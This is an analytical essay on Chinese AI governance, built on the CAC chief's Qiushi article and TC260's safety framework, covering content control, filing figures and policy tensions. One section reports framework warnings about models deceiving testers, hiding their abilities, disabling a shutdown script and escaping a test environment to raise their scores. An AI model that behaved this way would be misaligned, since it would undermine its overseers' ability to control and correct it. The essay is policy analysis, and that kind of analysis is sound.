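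By late 2025, Wang and Zhuang, two of the agency's leaders, also agreed in treating AI mainly as an extension of their existing security work. Wang presents the plenum's regulatory system as one of several new tasks "in the field of cybersecurity", alongside rules on cross-border data. The China Media Project read the same clause more broadly, connecting it with disastrous risks to humanity. The catastrophe Wang warns of is an attack that paralyses critical infrastructure. He also tells officials to guard against online threats to political and ideological security, but does not link those threats to AI.

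Wang and Zhuang differ more in what they take from Xi. Xi's full sentence is that there is no national security without cybersecurity and no modernization without informatization. Wang, writing about security, quoted the first half. He praised digital technology for driving growth, but mainly to argue that a more digital economy needs stronger protection. Zhuang built his 2023 article on the second half. In June 2026, when he had to explain the whole doctrine in People's Daily, he quoted both halves.

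## 2026: from governing content to governing models and agents

When Zhuang reviewed the record of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in December 2025, he devoted half a sentence to AI. A year later he wrote in Qiushi that the CAC had to govern large models and AI agents as well as what people post. He published two other articles in between, both in June 2026.

One was an essay on the digital economy in the journal *Study of Xi Jinping Economic Thought*. According to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026), the essay focused on how China should combine its growth ambitions with "hardening against risk".

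The other article, published in the People's Daily on 18 June, was on the doctrine of cyber power and also set tasks for the five-year plan that began in 2026. Zhuang included AI in three of them. To promote growth, he wanted faster AI innovation, an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy, and investment in "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. For security, he wanted stronger AI governance and better management of the filing system for large models. He also wanted China to take part in governing AI internationally.

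### The Politburo session behind the Qiushi article

The study session that the Qiushi article explains took place on 28 November 2025 and was about governing the online ecosystem. Law professor Shi Jianzhong gave the lecture. CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo* shows that Xi wanted "positive voices" and mainstream values to shape the internet, and that he told officials to crack down on "online chaos" and cut off the profits behind it.

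Xi discussed AI only briefly. He said AI and big data made the online ecosystem harder to govern but also provided new ways to govern it. He asked officials to encourage new technology, turn research into applications, and regulate security by category and level of risk. The Georgetown translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concluded in a note that Xi worries about control of online discourse but sees AI as helping that control more than threatening it.

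Zhuang opens with a much more dramatic quotation from the session: a Party that cannot pass the test of the internet cannot pass the test of long-term rule, and "this is by no means alarmism". Xinhua's summary does not include the line, but these summaries leave things out, so Xi may have said it there. The line was at least eight years old by then. Zhao Shumei, a Party historian at Renmin University, presented it in People's Daily in June 2026 as a standing warning from Xi to the whole Party.

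Zhuang supports the warning by arguing that people now live and work online, form their opinions there and encounter competing values. He says a healthy online ecosystem therefore helps to unite them behind the Party's programme, while a foul one weakens mainstream values, corrupts social morals and breaks down agreement about the country's development. He offers no evidence that online content has such large effects. The warning is also hard to disprove, because officials can credit any period of stability to tighter control and blame any unrest on too little of it. For local officials, the warning means in practice that internet governance is a political duty they cannot leave to technicians.

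### What Zhuang thinks has changed

The first change is in scale. In December 2025, China had 1.125 billion internet users, of whom 1.114 billion used social networks and 1.093 billion watched online video. AI now plays a part in every stage of producing and distributing what they see. Zhuang argues that it has made content much cheaper to create and spread, and true and false information harder to tell apart. In 2018 he worried that smartphones had given everyone "a microphone". Now he also has to deal with digital humans and with chatbots that imitate people.

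Zhuang also thinks that online abuses have become more varied, with the misuse of AI adding to older problems such as rumours and fraud. Many begin offline or abroad, or are profitable, so they come back after a crackdown.

The third change Zhuang describes is in the CAC's own work. The agency used to govern mainly information, but he now lists "information, data, algorithms, large models and agents". An agent is software that can plan a task and carry it out with other programs. He adds that the agency's methods are also changing, from managing mostly content to managing content, behaviour and the actors responsible.

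Zhuang doesn't explain why models and agents need different methods, but the reason is fairly clear. Censors can delete a post after somebody publishes it. A chatbot writes each answer on request, often for one person, so a regulator who wants to influence its answers has to look at the training data and the model. An agent can do harm without publishing anything, for example by transferring money or running malicious code.

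The CAC already had rules for algorithms and generative AI. Agents are the newest of the three, and Zhuang names no regulation written for them. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government was already turning its general principles into rules for agents, intended to keep users in control of decisions.

### The five groups of tasks

In each group, Zhuang praises past work, admits some difficulties and then gives instructions.

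| Group | Difficulties Zhuang admits | Main instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Many problems involve several departments; some platforms still put traffic before responsibility | Share information and enforce rules jointly; make platforms do more; encourage users to report illegal content |
| Online content | Audiences expect more targeted material; news of emergencies spreads quickly | Make propaganda for phones; answer public complaints; counter foreign "cognitive warfare" |
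| Online abuses | Bloggers chase traffic for money; old abuses return in new forms | Continue the Qinglang campaigns; verify bloggers' identities and qualifications; control access for new kinds of service |
| Law | New business models outpace the rules; offenders are hard to trace | Pass a basic law against online abuse; revise the rules on internet information services |
| Technology | AI and algorithms bring risks as well as benefits | Develop core technologies; file, assess and monitor new services; use technology to detect illegal content |

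Zhuang treats AI as both a propaganda tool and something to regulate. In the second group he says that recommendation algorithms, large models and agents have given the Party new channels and methods for reaching people. This supports the Georgetown translators' reading of Xi.

The legal tasks do not include a general law on AI. Zhuang calls the Interim Measures of 2023 the world's first dedicated legislation on generative AI, but his next priorities are online abuse and the older rules on internet services. He sets no deadline for any of the tasks. The instruction to control access for "new formats and new applications" could become important for AI companies. Zhuang's example is live streaming, but the wording is broad enough to cover a new type of AI service.

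### The AI risks he names

Zhuang calls new technology a "double-edged sword" and names three general dangers: inaccurate information, ethical failures and technology out of control (*jishu shikong*). His examples come under three technologies:

- Large models increase the risk of deepfakes, false information and "data poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from or consults.
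- Agents are moving towards making decisions for themselves, and online criminals can exploit them.
- Algorithms can trap people in filter bubbles, encourage addiction and produce biased results.

Deepfakes are a clear example of the first danger, false information, and addictive or biased algorithms are clear examples of the second, ethical failure. The third danger has no clear example. Agents that make their own decisions come closest, but the harm Zhuang describes comes from the criminals who use them. He does not discuss a model that resists its operators or pursues an aim nobody gave it.

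Still, Xinhua's summary of the Politburo session contains nothing like this phrase. Unless Xi used it in a part that Xinhua left out, Zhuang or his drafters added it.

### Does "security" include losing control of AI?

Documents written with the CAC's support go much further. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. ChinaTechNews reports that the first version dealt with autonomous behaviour that could rival human control and that version 2.0, in 2025, set out principles to stop AI from "breaking loose". Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work and its data and technology centre helped write it, according to the official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

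One of the five principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The committee warns that models may seize system privileges, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed their ability to predict and control it.

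TC260 treats agents quite differently from Zhuang. It includes the theft of an agent's credentials and the hijacking of its tools, which would cover the criminals Zhuang writes about. But it also describes an agent that starts with a legitimate task, breaks the rules to complete it, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack itself.

These texts support two readings of what the CAC means by AI security. The narrower reading is mainly about acceptable content and social order. Zhuang's examples fit it, as does his argument about the Party's survival, which depends on public opinion rather than the behaviour of machines. The broader reading also includes the risks of the most advanced systems. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites the framework's passage on self-acceleration as part of China's official response to AI's dangers. The Straits Times' *How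 China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at the American company Anthropic. CNA's article of the same title (2026) adds that these policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The two statements are compatible, since a government can prepare for a loss of control that it expects to prevent.

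The broader reading is right about the agency, but the narrower one better describes the Qiushi article. An article on the online ecosystem would naturally focus on content, so its omission of rogue models is weak evidence of how seriously the CAC takes them. But the two concerns do not have equal legal force. A company that lets its chatbot generate attacks on the socialist system breaks the Interim Measures. The framework is guidance from a standards committee, and its warnings about deception and self-improvement do not themselves create legal duties.

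### Who says "ideological security"?

In *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, Cowhig (2026) introduces an English translation of the Qiushi article by stating that ideological security is an important part of China's national security. This is Cowhig's own summary. Zhuang does not use the Chinese word for ideology, *yishi xingtai*, anywhere in the article. He writes of "mainstream thought and public opinion" and of development and security in general.

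In People's Daily in June, Zhuang came closer to raising ideological security, saying that the situation in the online "ideological field" was complex, but he did not use the term there either. His deputy Wang Jingtao had warned of threats to ideological security in 2025, so the idea was current in the agency.

English translations make the term seem more common than it is. In both versions of Xinhua's summary, Xi wants the internet to provide "ideological" guidance or leadership, but the Chinese word is *sixiang*, which means "thought". "Ideological security" fairly describes much of the policy, but writers shouldn't quote it as Zhuang's wording in 2026.

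### Counting users and deletions

Zhuang writes that more than 1,300 generative AI services have completed filing and together have over 5 billion registered users. That is more than four for each of China's 1.125 billion internet users, so these must be accounts, some of which may be inactive or belong to companies.

The figures show rapid growth. In August 2024, Zhuang cited more than 190 models with over 600 million registered users. The number of filed products has since risen almost sevenfold and the number of accounts more than eightfold, though he counted "models" then and "services" now, and several services can run on one model. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Zhuang does not report how many applications the CAC refused or how many filed services later broke the rules.

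His deletion figures are harder to interpret. He says that more than 60 Qinglang campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million illegal or undesirable items and dealt with 170 million accounts. A year earlier, in People's Daily, he reported 814 million items and nearly 170 million accounts for 2021 to 2024.

Subtracting one total from the other leaves 14 million items removed in 2025. The average for the previous four years was about 204 million a year, so removals would have fallen by 93%, and almost no accounts would have been punished in 2025. That is hard to believe, because the CAC kept running campaigns that year.

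There are several possible explanations. Platforms may have blocked more material before anyone could post it, leaving less to delete. The CAC may have changed its method of counting, revised the earlier total or stopped the later count before the end of 2025. Zhuang's wording helps only a little. He describes the deleted items in the same terms in both texts, but he refers to "harmful accounts" in the first and accounts that "violated laws or regulations" in the second. Without an explanation of the method, readers cannot safely treat 14 million as the figure for 2025.

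Neither total measures success. A large number of deletions can mean that censors are working hard, abuse is increasing or the definition of abuse has widened. Zhuang's propaganda figures have a similar weakness. He credits *Zhisheng*, a production made with the military's political department and the state broadcaster, with 7.991 billion views or other contacts across all media. That is about seven for every internet user in China, but the total doesn't show how many people chose to watch the production or what they thought of it.

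### Where innovation and content control conflict

Zhuang presents the growth in filed services as proof that China can promote AI while holding a "security bottom line". The increase is reasonable evidence that filing has not stopped the industry from growing, but it doesn't measure how many products companies delayed, weakened or never built because of the rules.

The conflict is sharpest in the design of chatbots. Users want direct answers to unpredictable questions, but a company that is legally responsible for every answer has good reason to make its model refuse anything politically doubtful. Zhuang asks for stronger "value guidance" of technology, which would give companies more reason to do this. He does not say how many mistakes the CAC will tolerate from a company that has taken reasonable precautions.

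Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cause a different problem. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers have promoted them partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence. But TC260 points out that users can also remove a model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Zhuang does not mention open models, and his main method, holding platforms responsible for the technology they offer, works poorly once a model is running on computers no platform controls.

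He also takes conflicting positions on personalisation. He complains that algorithms create filter bubbles and praises a "one-click" feature for escaping them. But elsewhere in the article, he observes that communication is increasingly targeted at specific audiences, and he wants official media to adapt. The Party would use the same techniques to show people more of its own material, so his objection is partly to the content people currently see in their filter bubbles.

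Zhuang proposes to reconcile innovation with control by supporting research, helping to put new technology to use, and varying supervision by type of service and level of risk. The last proposal is the most useful because it could spare a harmless tool the scrutiny that a popular chatbot receives, but he gives no categories or thresholds. He also says that development takes place "on the premise" of holding the security bottom line. This puts security before development more clearly than the usual comparison of the two to wings or wheels, though the CAC still decides where the line is.

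TC260's framework is more favorable to developers than Zhuang's article. It calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out a product under supervision and correct mistakes. Zhuang's article does neither. The framework would also grade risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale.

Supervision by risk also depends on measuring the risk. In a state media report on the framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Until the CAC has those tests, it can sort services by size and purpose much more easily than by how their models are likely to behave.
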